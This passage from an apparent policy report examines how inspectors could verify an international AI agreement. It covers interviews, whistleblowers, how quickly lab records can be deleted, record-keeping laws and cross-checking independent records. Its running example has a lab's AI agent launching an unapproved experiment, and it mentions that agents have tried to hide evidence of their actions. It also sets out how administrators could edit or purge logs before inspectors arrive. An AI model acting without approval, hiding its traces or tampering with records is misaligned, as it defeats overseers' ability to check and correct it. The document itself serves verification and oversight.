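Honest witnesses usually differ on details, so inspectors should worry more when several people use the same unusual phrases. They should also guard against their own assumptions. When Sellström later advised an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, many of his colleagues thought the culprit was obvious from the start, and some refused to consider alternatives. Before the first interview, an inspection team could write down the innocent explanations for run 400 and assign someone to argue for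 them.

### What staff cannot or will not say

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear because it depends on how well accomplices can lie, and the experience in Iraq supports this caution. They think a large group would struggle to lie convincingly, and frontier models do involve large groups, with 287 contributors credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini. But a violator could confine the secret to a few vetted, closely watched people, and a programme of small unapproved experiments might need only a handful.

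Employees who talk to inspectors may lose their jobs or, if their government ordered the violation, their freedom. An inspectorate's promise of safety would do little to reassure people who still live under that government. Scher suggests that national leaders publicly encourage whistleblowing and condemn secret projects, much as the CIA's director did in 1973 when he ordered staff to report any activities outside the agency's charter. This would reassure staff at a lab that broke the rules on its own initiative, but not at one following state orders.

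Most lab employees also have a contractual duty to protect trade secrets. The agreement should suspend that duty for answers on agreed topics, so that engineers don't have to judge during an interview what they may say. The two sides should agree only on the topics in advance, because a lab that saw the exact questions could script the answers.

Some staff will truthfully say they don't know what happened. The engineer can say what she asked her agent to do on 2 March, but not why it tried sorting while she slept. Such ignorance can still be useful evidence, since an approver who cannot describe an experiment she signed off that week probably gave it little thought. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to tell inspectors about it. Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as leaders, supervisors and data centre staff. Those people would know that agents were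 running, but not necessarily what the agents were testing.

### Polygraphs

A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in pulse and sweating, while a person answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff. But Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, notes that scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. He still supports funding research into lie detection, because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

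A weak lie detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose five of 200 employees are lying about a violation, and inspectors test all 200 with a device that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 15% of honest people. It would flag four liars and about 29 honest employees, so inspectors would have to investigate about 33 people and would still miss one liar.

Baker and colleagues decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse. A government could use one on a lab's staff to find out who had talked to the inspectors. That danger seems a good reason to leave polygraphs out of an AI agreement.

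### Whistleblowers

An employee can accidentally reveal a violation in an interview, whereas a whistleblower chooses to report one. Scher ranks whistleblowers first and interviews fourth among his eight ways to find covert projects. The two work best together because routine interviews give whistleblowers a safe chance to speak.

Interviews may be the only safe way for employees to tell inspectors what they know. Encrypted messages and anonymous browsing do not protect an employee whose computer is compromised or who works in view of a camera. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the lab regularly send relevant staff to the inspectors' building. There, an employee could read on a computer what the lab had declared about her own work and say whether it was true. A representative of the lab and one of the inspectors would be in the room, but neither could see the screen, so the lab's secrets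 would stay hidden from the inspectors and the lab would not see what had caught her attention.

Money can also encourage reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million. A treaty inspectorate would have no fines to share, so member states would need to pay into a fund for rewards. The inspectorate should pay only for reports it can confirm independently, since large rewards invite false ones.

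The two sides could limit leaks by agreeing that a whistleblower may describe the violation and tell inspectors where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code. For run 400, a date and a job number would be enough.

Labs may eventually have few human witnesses left. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring labs to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A lab could remove this training, but any of the people who did so could tell the inspectors.

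## How quickly records can be altered or deleted

Inspectors can question an engineer months after an experiment, but the records needed to check her answers may be gone by then. Some lab software deletes its records after an hour, while some keeps them indefinitely. An administrator can change or delete most records within minutes.

The table gives default retention periods, which are how long records last if the lab doesn't change the software's settings. Most come from the makers' manuals: SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* for Slurm's database, Weights & Biases' *How can I recover deleted runs*, the Git manual, and GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise* and *Restoring a deleted repository*. The period for cluster events, which are short notices that a job has started, failed or moved, comes from *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins*, a support page by Platform9, a company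 that manages Kubernetes clusters. The times needed to alter or delete records are rough estimates for someone who already has the necessary rights.

| Record | Who can change it | Time needed | What may remain | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records (Slurm) | Database administrators | Seconds for one record; an hour or so for a new expiry rule | Usage totals, backups, and an archive if the lab turned it on | No expiry |
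| Cluster events (Kubernetes) | Cluster administrators | Minutes | Copies, if the lab sends events to other storage | 1 hour |
| Tracker runs (Weights & Biases) | Users with the right to delete runs | Seconds | The deleted run, for a while; the scheduler's record of the same job | Deleted runs: 7 days |
| Repository history (Git and GitHub) | Anyone who may overwrite a branch; owners can delete the whole repository | Minutes | Colleagues' copies; abandoned commits | Log entries for abandoned commits: 30 days; deleted repository: 90 days |
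| Agent transcripts | Anyone who can write to the stored files, possibly including the agent | Seconds | Backups; logs on the servers that ran the model | No common period |
| Chat messages | Often the sender; administrators | Seconds | Other people's copies; traces on a phone | No common period |
| Cloud audit logs (GitHub's, as an example) | The provider; if the lab runs its own GitHub server, the owner sets the period | Minutes to shorten the period | Copies in outside storage | 180 days, but 7 for Git events such as pushes |

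Labs have no common retention period for agent transcripts, which are the best evidence of who designed an experiment. Unless the agreement sets a minimum, each lab can decide how long to keep them.

Labs also change the defaults. SchedMD's sample settings file deletes job records after 12 months and the records of each job's steps after one month. It archives the job records before deleting them, but not the step records. By default, the archive goes into the computer's temporary folder, which many systems empty when they restart. On Amazon's managed version of Slurm, records last as long as the cluster exists, according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*, so a lab that closed a rented cluster to save money might lose its job records too. Since version 26.05, Slurm can delete stored job scripts separately from the job records, according to *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database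 in 26.05*. Inspectors could then find a job's record but not the script that would show its settings.

### Expiry, deletion and editing

A record can expire automatically, or someone can delete it or change its contents. Inspectors can often tell which happened from what is left.

Routine expiry removes all records older than a set age, regardless of whose they are. If expiry explains why the invented lab's scheduler has no jobs from before 1 March, the settings should contain the rule that removed them. Slurm keeps usage totals separately from job records and by default never deletes the totals, so they should still cover the earlier months. Inspectors should also ask when the lab set the rule. A 12-month limit set two years ago is ordinary housekeeping, but if an administrator cut the limit to 12 hours on the afternoon the notice arrived, the deletion was deliberate even though the software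 carried it out.

Deleting particular records usually leaves gaps. Slurm numbers jobs in sequence, so if someone removed the 400 overnight runs, the list would skip their numbers but still show other people's jobs from that night. The engineer's account would still show about 80 chip-hours of use. Other systems may also refer to the deleted records. For example, the tracker lists commit f27d for run 400.

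However, a commit may be missing for an innocent reason. Commit f27d was on the engineer's own branch, and many teams delete such branches after merging the work. Git then treats the commit as abandoned, and its clean-up command can remove it within weeks. The automatic clean-up runs only once a repository has about 6,700 loose objects (the files in which Git stores its contents) or more than 50 packs of them, so an abandoned commit can survive for months in a quiet repository but disappear much sooner from a busy one.

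Edits to existing records are the hardest changes to notice because the set of records still looks complete. Suppose an engineer approved a job at 09:30, hours after an agent had launched it, and an administrator later changed the approval time to 01:30. The edit would leave no missing numbers or broken references. Slurm can optionally log who sends requests to its database service, but a change made directly in the underlying database would bypass that service. To detect the edit, inspectors would need an older copy of the record, or a record of the same approval from a system that the administrator did not control.

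### What could be gone before inspectors arrive

The table compares the default periods with the longest waits under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are 39 hours for a declared site and 120 hours for an undeclared one.

| Record at the moment of notice | After 39 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster events | All gone | All gone |
| Seven days of Git events on GitHub | The latest 129 hours' worth left | The latest 48 hours' worth left |
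| A tracker run that someone deletes on hearing the news | Recoverable for another 129 hours | Recoverable for another 48 hours |
| A repository that someone deletes on hearing the news | Recoverable for about 88 more days | Recoverable for 85 more days |
| Scheduler records | All left, unless someone removes them | All left, unless someone removes them |

GitHub keeps records of Git events, such as pushes, for seven days. These records can show who replaced a branch's history. A five-day notice period would use up five of those days, but a challenge inspection may come months after the suspected violation. The record of a push on 3 March would expire on 10 March, probably before any other government had grounds for an accusation, and a shorter notice period would not recover it.

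Deliberate tampering is the greater danger during the wait, since even 39 hours is enough to delete or edit any record in the first table. The lab can also shorten some of the retention periods. Git lets users reduce the grace period for abandoned commits to zero. A lab that runs its own GitHub server can reduce how long the audit log is kept, and the server then permanently deletes older entries from its disk, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*.

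Evidence at a chemical plant is harder to remove. Operators would have to drain and scrub the equipment, then dispose of the waste. Inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent as soon as they reach the perimeter. The Chemical Weapons Convention assumes that traces will survive. Even where a state restricts the analysis to listed chemicals, inspectors may also look for "appropriate degradation products", the substances into which those chemicals break down.

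Deleted files can leave residues too, and forensic software can sometimes recover them. But how long the residues last depends largely on the lab's own settings and on how soon its computers reuse the storage space. The Convention's exit records would miss a deletion because no vehicle has to leave the site. With the minimum notice, those records can also start as late as 24 hours after the state learns of the inspection.

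### Antitrust inspections in Europe

The European Commission makes unannounced inspections of companies it suspects of price-fixing and similar agreements. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection. Three cases show what can happen to evidence even when inspectors are already in the building.

In May 2006 inspectors searched the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON Energie. They could not finish in a day, so they locked the documents they had selected in a room and put a plastic seal on the door. Peeling off such a seal reveals the word "VOID", which cannot be removed. The word was showing the next morning, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012). DW reported that there were also bits of glue around the seal, as if someone had tried to stick it back. The inspectors had taken the key but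 did not know that 20 master keys also opened the door, according to Courthouse News' *German Utility Must Pay $47.5M for Tampering*.

The Commission never established whether any documents were missing, because the inspectors had not yet listed them. It fined E.ON €38 million, or 0.14% of turnover, for breaking the seal. E.ON argued that the seal might have been defective. The court replied that a company needs evidence for such a claim, since otherwise the Commission could never rely on seals.

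In the second case, inspectors arrived on 24 November 2009 at the Prague offices of Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH), a Czech energy group. They had the IT department give four senior people's email accounts new passwords that only the inspectors knew. About an hour and a half later, one of the four, who was working from home, phoned to say he could not log in. The head of the department had not passed on the order, so a technician reset his password. The inspectors found out the next day, when their password failed. The account's access log showed continuous use for more than 22 hours, according to the General Court (2014).

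On the third day the inspectors noticed that another of the four, an executive director, had no new messages in his inbox. He had asked the IT department to hold back his incoming mail, which was waiting on a server. The Commission fined EPH and a subsidiary €2.5 million, about 0.25% of turnover. It treated the password reset as negligence and the diverted mail as intentional. The companies argued that the messages on the reopened account were safe on the server. The General Court held that the Commission had to prove only that someone had gained access to the blocked account, not that anyone had deleted or changed a message. The Commission also did not have to search for backups.

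In March 2023 inspectors visited the French offices of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). A senior employee learned that he was a target and deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. He then handed over his phone, and nobody told the inspectors about the deletion. Their forensic specialists detected it and, with the company's help, restored most or possibly all of the relevant messages, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024). The Commission set the fine at 0.3% of turnover, then halved it to €15.9 million because IFF had cooperated. It did not accept the recovery of the messages as a defence.

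These companies had no notice, and one blocked account was open again the same afternoon. A lab with 39 hours' notice would have far more opportunity to alter or delete records. The cases include only those in which inspectors noticed something, so they cannot be used to estimate how often companies destroy evidence successfully.

The fines may also be too small to deter obstruction. E.ON's was large in absolute terms, but the Commission could have fined the company up to 10% of its turnover if it had proved an illegal agreement. A guilty company might reasonably prefer the smaller fine for obstruction. The Commission acknowledges this problem in its *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024), which states that companies must not benefit from obstruction.

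### Preserving records from the moment of notice

European companies must take all appropriate steps to preserve evidence once the Commission notifies them of an inspection, which it does when inspectors arrive. Under a treaty, the notice would come hours or days before they arrive. The treaty should therefore make a preservation order take effect automatically when notice is given, before the team arrives or the two sides agree on what inspectors may see.

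The order would cover every system in the lab's inventory and require the lab to stop manual deletion and switch off expiry rules. Some software already supports this. On a company's own GitHub server, for example, a legal hold prevents the system from purging a deleted repository after 90 days. Cluster events are harder to preserve because Kubernetes discards them after an hour to protect the cluster's internal database, which Mirantis warns can exceed its limit if it stores too many events. The lab would do better to copy the events to other storage than to keep them all in that database.

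An order to preserve records cannot recover those that have already expired. It also doesn't stop people who hear of the inspection early from altering or deleting records before the order arrives, and it works only if the people whose conduct is in question obey it.

Cloud providers could reduce that dependence by copying the records themselves. For the invented lab, the Finnish data centre company would copy the scheduler database and the agent transcripts, and the American code host would copy the repositories. If the inspectorate notified both companies an hour before it notified China, they could finish copying the most important records before the administrators in Shanghai knew. The providers would keep the copies sealed until inspectors and the lab had agreed on access, so the copying alone would not reveal any secrets to inspectors.

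The lab owns the Malaysian cluster, so no provider could copy the records there. A provider might also warn a valuable customer. If the lab had encrypted its files with its own key, the provider could preserve them but inspectors could not read them without the lab's cooperation. A copy would also include any edit that someone had made the week before.

Another safeguard is to suspend people's rights to delete and alter records. The Finnish cluster has 14 administrators, and the data centre company could limit them all to read-only access to the job records and transcripts until inspectors arrived. In EPH, the block on the accounts failed because a technician could lift it and did not know that he shouldn't. Only someone outside the lab should therefore be able to restore an administrator's powers, and everyone on the help desk should know about the order.

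A working lab cannot stop deleting files entirely. It has to clear old model files to make room for new ones, and privacy law may require it to erase a customer's data on request. A freeze on deletion should therefore cover only the records that inspectors need. Someone must also keep emergency powers in case a system fails, and that person could misuse them. A lab can always take back control of a cluster it owns.

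The digital counterpart of exit monitoring would start when the lab receives notice of an inspection. It would log the time, destination and amount of data for each connection leaving the lab's systems, but not the contents. Inspectors could check the log for a sudden transfer to an unfamiliar storage account. They might well miss a small transfer, because a few hundred transcripts are tiny compared with the traffic of a company that serves millions of customers. The log also would not cover files carried out on a thumb drive.

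Deletion sends nothing out of the building, so the monitoring also has to cover what administrators do inside. The lab could continuously copy its administrative logs to storage that it cannot alter. GitHub customers can already stream their audit logs to outside storage, according to GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*. Inspectors could then see, for example, which account deleted 400 records at 15:10, but not what the records contained. If an administrator switched off the logging first, the stream would have a gap that inspectors could at least ask about.

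The inspectors at E.ON also sealed the documents before listing them. A lab could avoid the same problem by computing a hash of each file of records within an hour of the notice and sending the hashes to the inspectorate. On arrival, inspectors would recompute the hashes to see which files had changed. The hashes would not disclose the files' contents, and the list would be small enough to email. Files in use change constantly, so the lab would have to close each one before hashing it and continue in a new file. This method would not detect changes made before the first hashes were computed, whether in the hour after the notice or in the month before it.

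These measures need to be backed by a penalty. A treaty inspectorate could not fine a lab a share of its turnover, but the agreement could follow the General Court's reasoning and treat a breach of the preservation order as a violation in its own right, so inspectors would not have to prove what had been lost. The agreement could also let inspectors presume that missing records would have counted against the lab, which would remove the advantage of destroying them. However, AI agents have tried to hide evidence of their actions, so a missing record does not necessarily mean that anyone at the lab intended to deceive inspectors. The lab should be able to rebut the presumption by showing how the record disappeared, for instance with the outside copy of its administrative logs.

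## Record-keeping duties and common log formats

A preservation order protects only the records that still exist when the notice arrives. Suppose the invented lab deletes agent transcripts after 90 days, and the notice arrives six months after run 400. The transcript that would have shown who chose to sort the data is already gone, and the lab has not violated the order. A standing duty to keep records applies whether or not anyone suspects the lab. If the agreement required labs to keep transcripts for two years, inspectors could report the missing one as a breach without proving what it contained.

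American financial regulators can already penalize a firm for failing to keep records without showing that the missing records would have revealed fraud. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, must keep their business communications. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined JPMorgan's broker-dealer $125 million because staff had discussed business over WhatsApp, text and personal email, and the firm had not kept the messages.

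For this to work at an AI lab, inspectors must know which records should exist. The duty should therefore cover every job on the lab's research clusters, including those that people submit themselves. If only agents' jobs needed records, a lab could explain any gap by saying that a person had launched the job.

Some records will be lost by accident. An agreement could require labs to report each loss when they discover it and treat an unreported loss as a more serious breach than a reported one. This would be safer than tolerating a small error rate, because in a lab that runs 200,000 jobs a month, a 0.1% tolerance would excuse 200 missing records, enough to hide many unapproved experiments.

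Managers could also certify that the archive is complete. Scher suggests that five or more employees in different divisions periodically state that no restricted research is under way. He compares these statements to certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify financial reports and imposes criminal penalties for false statements. The employee statements would cost little, but he expects them to fail against a highly competent violator.

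### Existing record-keeping laws

The table compares five sets of rules.

| Rules | Who must keep records | Which records | How long | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (not yet in application) | Providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems | Logs that the system generates automatically | At least six months | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
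| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Passages they redact from safety documents they must publish | Five years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, but failure to retain is not a listed violation |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Much the same developers | Much the same passages | Five years | Up to $1 million per violation |
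| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Trading records and business communications | Six years for main trading records, three for communications | SEC penalties |
| US medicines rules (21 CFR Parts 11 and 211) | Drug manufacturers | Production records, with a trail of who changed them and when | At least one year after the batch expires | Warning letters, seizure or import bans |

None of these rules requires a lab to keep logs of the AI agents it uses for research. The European duty is the closest in form, because it requires high-risk AI systems to log their own operation. But "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the Act exempts research and development on AI models before they reach the market. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, which is much less than a record of each experiment. The required retention period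 of six months would also be too short for a treaty, since a challenge inspection could easily come later.

The two American state laws cover a lab's internal use of its models only through summaries. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must normally send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not have to keep the agent logs behind the summary. The duty to retain records applies only when a developer redacts a document it publishes. California requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

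The original version of New York's RAISE Act required more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to keep documentation about safety protocols for five years and show it unredacted to state officials. An outside auditor would also have checked each large developer every year. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced that version. Even the original covered only safety paperwork, so it would not have required a developer to keep a transcript of run 400.

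The amended Act provides one possible way to enforce log retention, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a lab promised in its framework to keep its research agents' logs for five years, New York could fine it for deleting them early. However, labs write their own frameworks, so they can leave the promise out.

Two federal bills proposed in 2026 would also require information about internal models. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require confidential risk summaries. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can automate AI research or materially speed it up. Both bills call for reports to the government, which are much less useful to an inspector than the records themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging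 Technology at Georgetown University, found that outsiders currently depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

The older rules for brokers and drug makers are more useful as models for storage. The SEC used to require brokers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they may instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that a reviewer can recreate the original. The rules for drug makers similarly forbid corrections that obscure the earlier entry. An AI agreement could use both methods. Approvals should go into storage that nobody can overwrite, because a lab has no good reason to change one after the launch. Purpose labels sometimes need correcting, so a log of changes would suit them better.

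### A minimum record for each job

Scher's examples of records that labs might have to keep include meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads. To check the sample rule, inspectors need a few facts about each job in one place. The table lists nine proposed fields, filled in for run 400. The last column gives the nearest match for each field in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for logs of AI models and agents.

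| Field | Invented entry for run 400 | Nearest OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Agent 0412, which submits jobs | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| Model version | Internal coding model, build of 24 February | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Instructing person | The engineer, 2 March, 18:32 | None |
| Approving person and time | The engineer, 2 March, 18:40, for changes to learning rate and batch size | None |
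| Parent event | Parent agent's instruction to submit run 400, 3 March, 07:57 | None in this list |
| Code version | Commit f27d, with a hash of the settings file | None |
| Job number | 718400 | None |
| Computing used | 8 chips for 90 seconds, or 0.2 chip-hours | Token counts only |
| Stated purpose | Improve the flagship's training by sorting data by difficulty | None |

An inspector could find the violation from this record alone by comparing the approval with the purpose. Software could make the same comparison across thousands of records and flag the jobs whose transcripts inspectors should review more closely.

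Some fields are more reliable than others. The scheduler can fill in the job number and computing used, and the approval system can supply the approver and time. But the purpose comes from the agent or the engineer, either of whom could falsely describe the run as routine testing. The lab should write the record before the job starts and add the computing used when it ends, since a record written entirely afterwards could include an invented approval. If a person designed and launched the job without an agent, the lab should record that fact and the person's name.

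### What OpenTelemetry's format leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software produces about its own operation. Engineers use the data to find faults and track costs. If every lab used the same format, inspectors could use the same search tools everywhere instead of learning each lab's private system.

Its list for generative AI describes the agent and model well. It has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, which helps when a general name such as "gpt-4" can refer to several versions. It also has fields for the conversation, the agent's instructions, and each tool call and its result.

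The list has no fields for the person who instructed the agent, the approver, the time of approval or the experiment's purpose. Stored messages have a role, such as "user", but in a child agent's log the "user" may be another agent. The list also lacks fields for the job number and code version. Both may appear in the stored text of a launch command and its result, but inspectors would have to extract them. OpenTelemetry can link an event to its parent through its general tracing system, and it has separate lists of fields for user accounts, source code and other matters. A lab could borrow from those lists, but an agreement would still have to define and require the approval fields.

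A lab could also follow the standard without storing any transcripts. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, makes capturing prompts and outputs optional and requires software that captures them to include a way to turn capture off, partly for privacy. The newer list lets software filter or shorten messages. These options make sense for a company monitoring a customer service chatbot, but a treaty would have to forbid them for research agents.

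The standard's generative AI conventions are also still in development, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure software. An agreement should therefore name a fixed version and set dates for moving to new ones. Otherwise, two labs could both claim to comply while using different field names.

### The size and cost of the archive

Storing this text would be cheap. Anthropic has not published how much text the 30,000 or so agents on its main internal platform produce. Assume that each agent reads and writes a million new tokens a day, and that each token takes four bytes to store. The daily total is

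30,000 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes = 120 gigabytes,

or about 44 terabytes a year. A few large hard drives could hold that.

Anthropic's monitoring figures allow a rough check on the assumption of a million tokens a day per agent. Mint reported about a billion agent decisions for August, which comes to about 1,075 a day for each agent. A million tokens a day would then allow about 930 tokens per decision. That is reasonable for a short command and its output, but too low if agents often read long files, so the true total could be several times higher.

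The way a lab stores the text matters more. Each time an agent calls its model, the software usually sends the earlier conversation again, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the chat history that the model received. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each of which adds 5,000 new tokens. The session contains 500,000 new tokens, but a log that stores the whole history at every call would contain

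5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 25.25 million tokens,

which is about 50 times as much. At that rate the archive would grow by about 2,200 terabytes a year. A lab can avoid most of this by storing each message once and referring back to it.

At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping one year's text would cost about $10,500 a year. Even the wasteful version would cost about $530,000, roughly the pay of one senior frontier AI engineer. The minimum records would need far less space. If each of the 30,000 agents launched ten jobs a day and each record took two kilobytes, a year's records would total about 220 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

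These estimates leave out training data and saved copies of models, which can be enormous. The duty should not extend to every experimental model, because storage could then become a serious expense. Connecting the approval system, the scheduler and the agent software would probably cost a lab more than storing the text, and the lab would also have to pay people to secure the archive and answer inspectors' requests. But a lab could not credibly claim that it deletes transcripts because storing them is too expensive.

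### Objections to long retention

The strongest reason to delete old records is that a full archive would show which ideas a lab tried, which failed and why. Anthropic redacted this kind of information from METR's report. But a lab could keep the archive without disclosing it, by holding it itself and giving the inspectorate only hashes of it. The lab and the inspectorate would still have to agree on what inspectors may read.

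Lawyers often advise companies to delete records they no longer need, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand any that remain. In 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and other publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. Copyright holders, shareholders or former employees could make similar demands for research transcripts.

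New York's RAISE Act protects safety incident reports from public records requests, but that would not stop a court from ordering a lab to produce its own files. Countries that join a treaty could bar litigants from using records that a lab keeps only because the treaty requires them. They should define that protection narrowly, because if it covered everything in the archive, a lab could use the treaty to hide evidence from people its models had harmed.

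Transcripts pose a bigger privacy problem than the minimum record, which names only a few employees. OpenTelemetry warns that stored messages are likely to contain personal information, and a research agent may have read customers' conversations while looking for training data. European law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, unless European or national law requires them to keep it. Labs could reduce the conflict with record-keeping duties by keeping customer data out of research agents' reach, or by storing it separately and deleting it sooner.

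Employees also have reason to worry, because years of typed instructions could help a manager find out who doubted a project, or who noticed a violation shortly before the inspectorate heard of it and may have reported it. The agreement should forbid managers from searching the archive for this and require a log of every search.

Theft is the most serious danger, because a thief could take years of research at once. At the lower estimate, a year's text would take about four days to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. Encryption would help, especially if no single employee held the whole key, and so would keeping older files on storage with no network connection. Deleting an archive would be safer than either measure.

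The minimum records and the transcripts should be kept for different lengths of time. The minimum records contain few technical secrets, so a lab could keep them for five years or more at little risk. Full transcripts might need to be kept for only two years, or longer if inspectors have asked about them. If a suspicion arose in the third year, inspectors could still see that the engineer had not approved run 400, but they could no longer read what led her agent to try it.

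## Comparing independent records to find fabrication

A lab could keep every record for the required time and still have falsified some of them. Inspectors can look for false records by comparing different records of the same event. If an administrator changes a job's start time, the new time has to match the experiment tracker, the agent transcript, the team's messages and the cloud provider's bill to avoid detection. The administrator may be able to change some of these, but not the copies that other organisations hold.

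### Which records are independent

Two records are independent if no single person or organisation could have falsified both. The invented lab's scheduler, tracker and approval system are separate databases, but if one team in Shanghai administers all three, their agreement is weak evidence that the records are accurate. A monthly usage report built from the scheduler's database adds no evidence, because it repeats any false entries.

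The table ranks the main sources from least to most independent of the lab.

| Source | Who could falsify it | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own databases | The lab's administrators | Details of every job | One team may control them all |
| Staff | Each person, perhaps under pressure from the lab | Purposes and unwritten decisions | Poor memory or coaching |
| Outside code host | The host; the lab's users supply the contents | When code arrived | Doesn't show whether the code ran |
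| Cloud bills | The provider; the lab can change only its own copy | How many chips the lab rented, and when | No bill for clusters the lab owns |
| Chip and parts suppliers | Each supplier | How many chips the lab has | Nothing about how the lab uses them |
| Electricity company | The company | How hard a whole site worked | Cannot separate one job from another |

The most independent sources contain the least detail. An electricity company has no reason to protect a lab, but it doesn't know who approved an experiment. Outside records can confirm that a job ran and roughly when, but evidence that it was approved usually comes from the lab itself.

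The ranking also assumes that the lab is acting alone. If the government ordered the violation, a state-owned electricity company would not be an independent source. For the invented lab, the Finnish data centre company would then be a better source than any supplier in China.

Outside sources can have their own motives too. Sellström recalls that Western intelligence agencies, influenced by the ambition to topple Saddam Hussein, fed his inspectors endless stories of Iraqi violations. For the same reason, an AI inspectorate should be careful with a tip from a rival government.

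### The traces of one experiment

On 5 March the engineer at the hypothetical lab proposed a larger test of sorting the training data by difficulty. Suppose the test ran on 512 chips in the Finnish cluster for 72 hours from 10 March, which is 36,864 chip-hours. It should have left records in many places, and those records would contradict each other if someone had removed the run, or made it up to account for chips that did other work.

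| Place | Expected trace | Contradiction if someone removed the run | Contradiction if someone invented the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | A job with a number, times and machines | A missing job number; usage totals that are too high | Other jobs on the same machines at the same time |
| Tracker | Three days of regular measurements | Later runs that build on a missing one | Results that nobody can reproduce |
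| Code host | A commit that arrived before 10 March | Code for a test that apparently never ran | A commit that arrived after the run had used it |
| Storage | Copies of the model, saved every few hours | Saved models that belong to no run | No saved models, or all of them saved at once |
| Team messages and staff | Discussion of the plan and the result | People discussing a result with no source | Nobody remembers a three-day test on 512 chips |
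| Data centre company | Three days of heavy use on its meters and bill | Heavy use with no matching job | No heavy use |

Several contradictions that all involve the same three days are much harder to explain than one missing trace, which may only mean that the team deleted the saved models to free up space.

Inspectors need to make the comparison in both directions. If they start with the lab's list of jobs and look for each one in the outside records, they can find invented runs but not removed ones. To find removed runs, they have to start with the data centre company's figures and ask the lab which jobs account for them.

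This method works much better for the large test than for run 400, which used eight chips for 90 seconds. A run that small would not be noticeable on an electricity meter and would add only a trivial amount to a bill. The only useful outside record might be the code host's record of when it received commit f27d, which would exist only if the engineer's computer had sent the commit there.

### Iraq's imports of growth medium

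UN inspectors used outside records to expose a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Until mid-1995, Iraq said its military work on germs had been a small research project with ten staff. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had inspected Iraq since 1991, doubted this because Iraq had bought growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria.

Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kg of the medium in 1988, as UNSCOM (1995) reported that April. Iraq said it was for hospital tests, but by its own account its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The shipment would have lasted them at least

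39,000 / 200 = 195 years,

and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five.

Other details contradicted the hospital story. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg because it spoils quickly once open, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg and did not include the types hospitals used most. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, yet its health ministry bought kilogram quantities of two media only months after another agency imported 2¼ tons of the same ones.

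Inspectors located about 22 tons of the medium and could not account for the other 17. Iraq claimed it had sent the missing medium to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had not resupplied those hospitals, even though it still had plenty in good condition. Iraq also produced documents as proof of the deliveries, then admitted it had "recreated" the documents.

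The inspectors could get the import figures without relying on Iraq, which could forge a hospital's receipts but not a foreign seller's invoices. Their evidence included information from former suppliers, according to the UN (2003). The news agency JTA reported that UNSCOM wrote to several governments in December 1994 asking about sales, and that Israel supplied papers documenting ten tons from a British company.

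On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). It still denied putting them into weapons. Inspectors suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production and consumption figures to account for the missing medium. Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads only in August, after the general who had run the weapons programmes fled to Jordan. The purchase records had shown that Iraq lied about hospitals, but they could not show what it had done with the agents.

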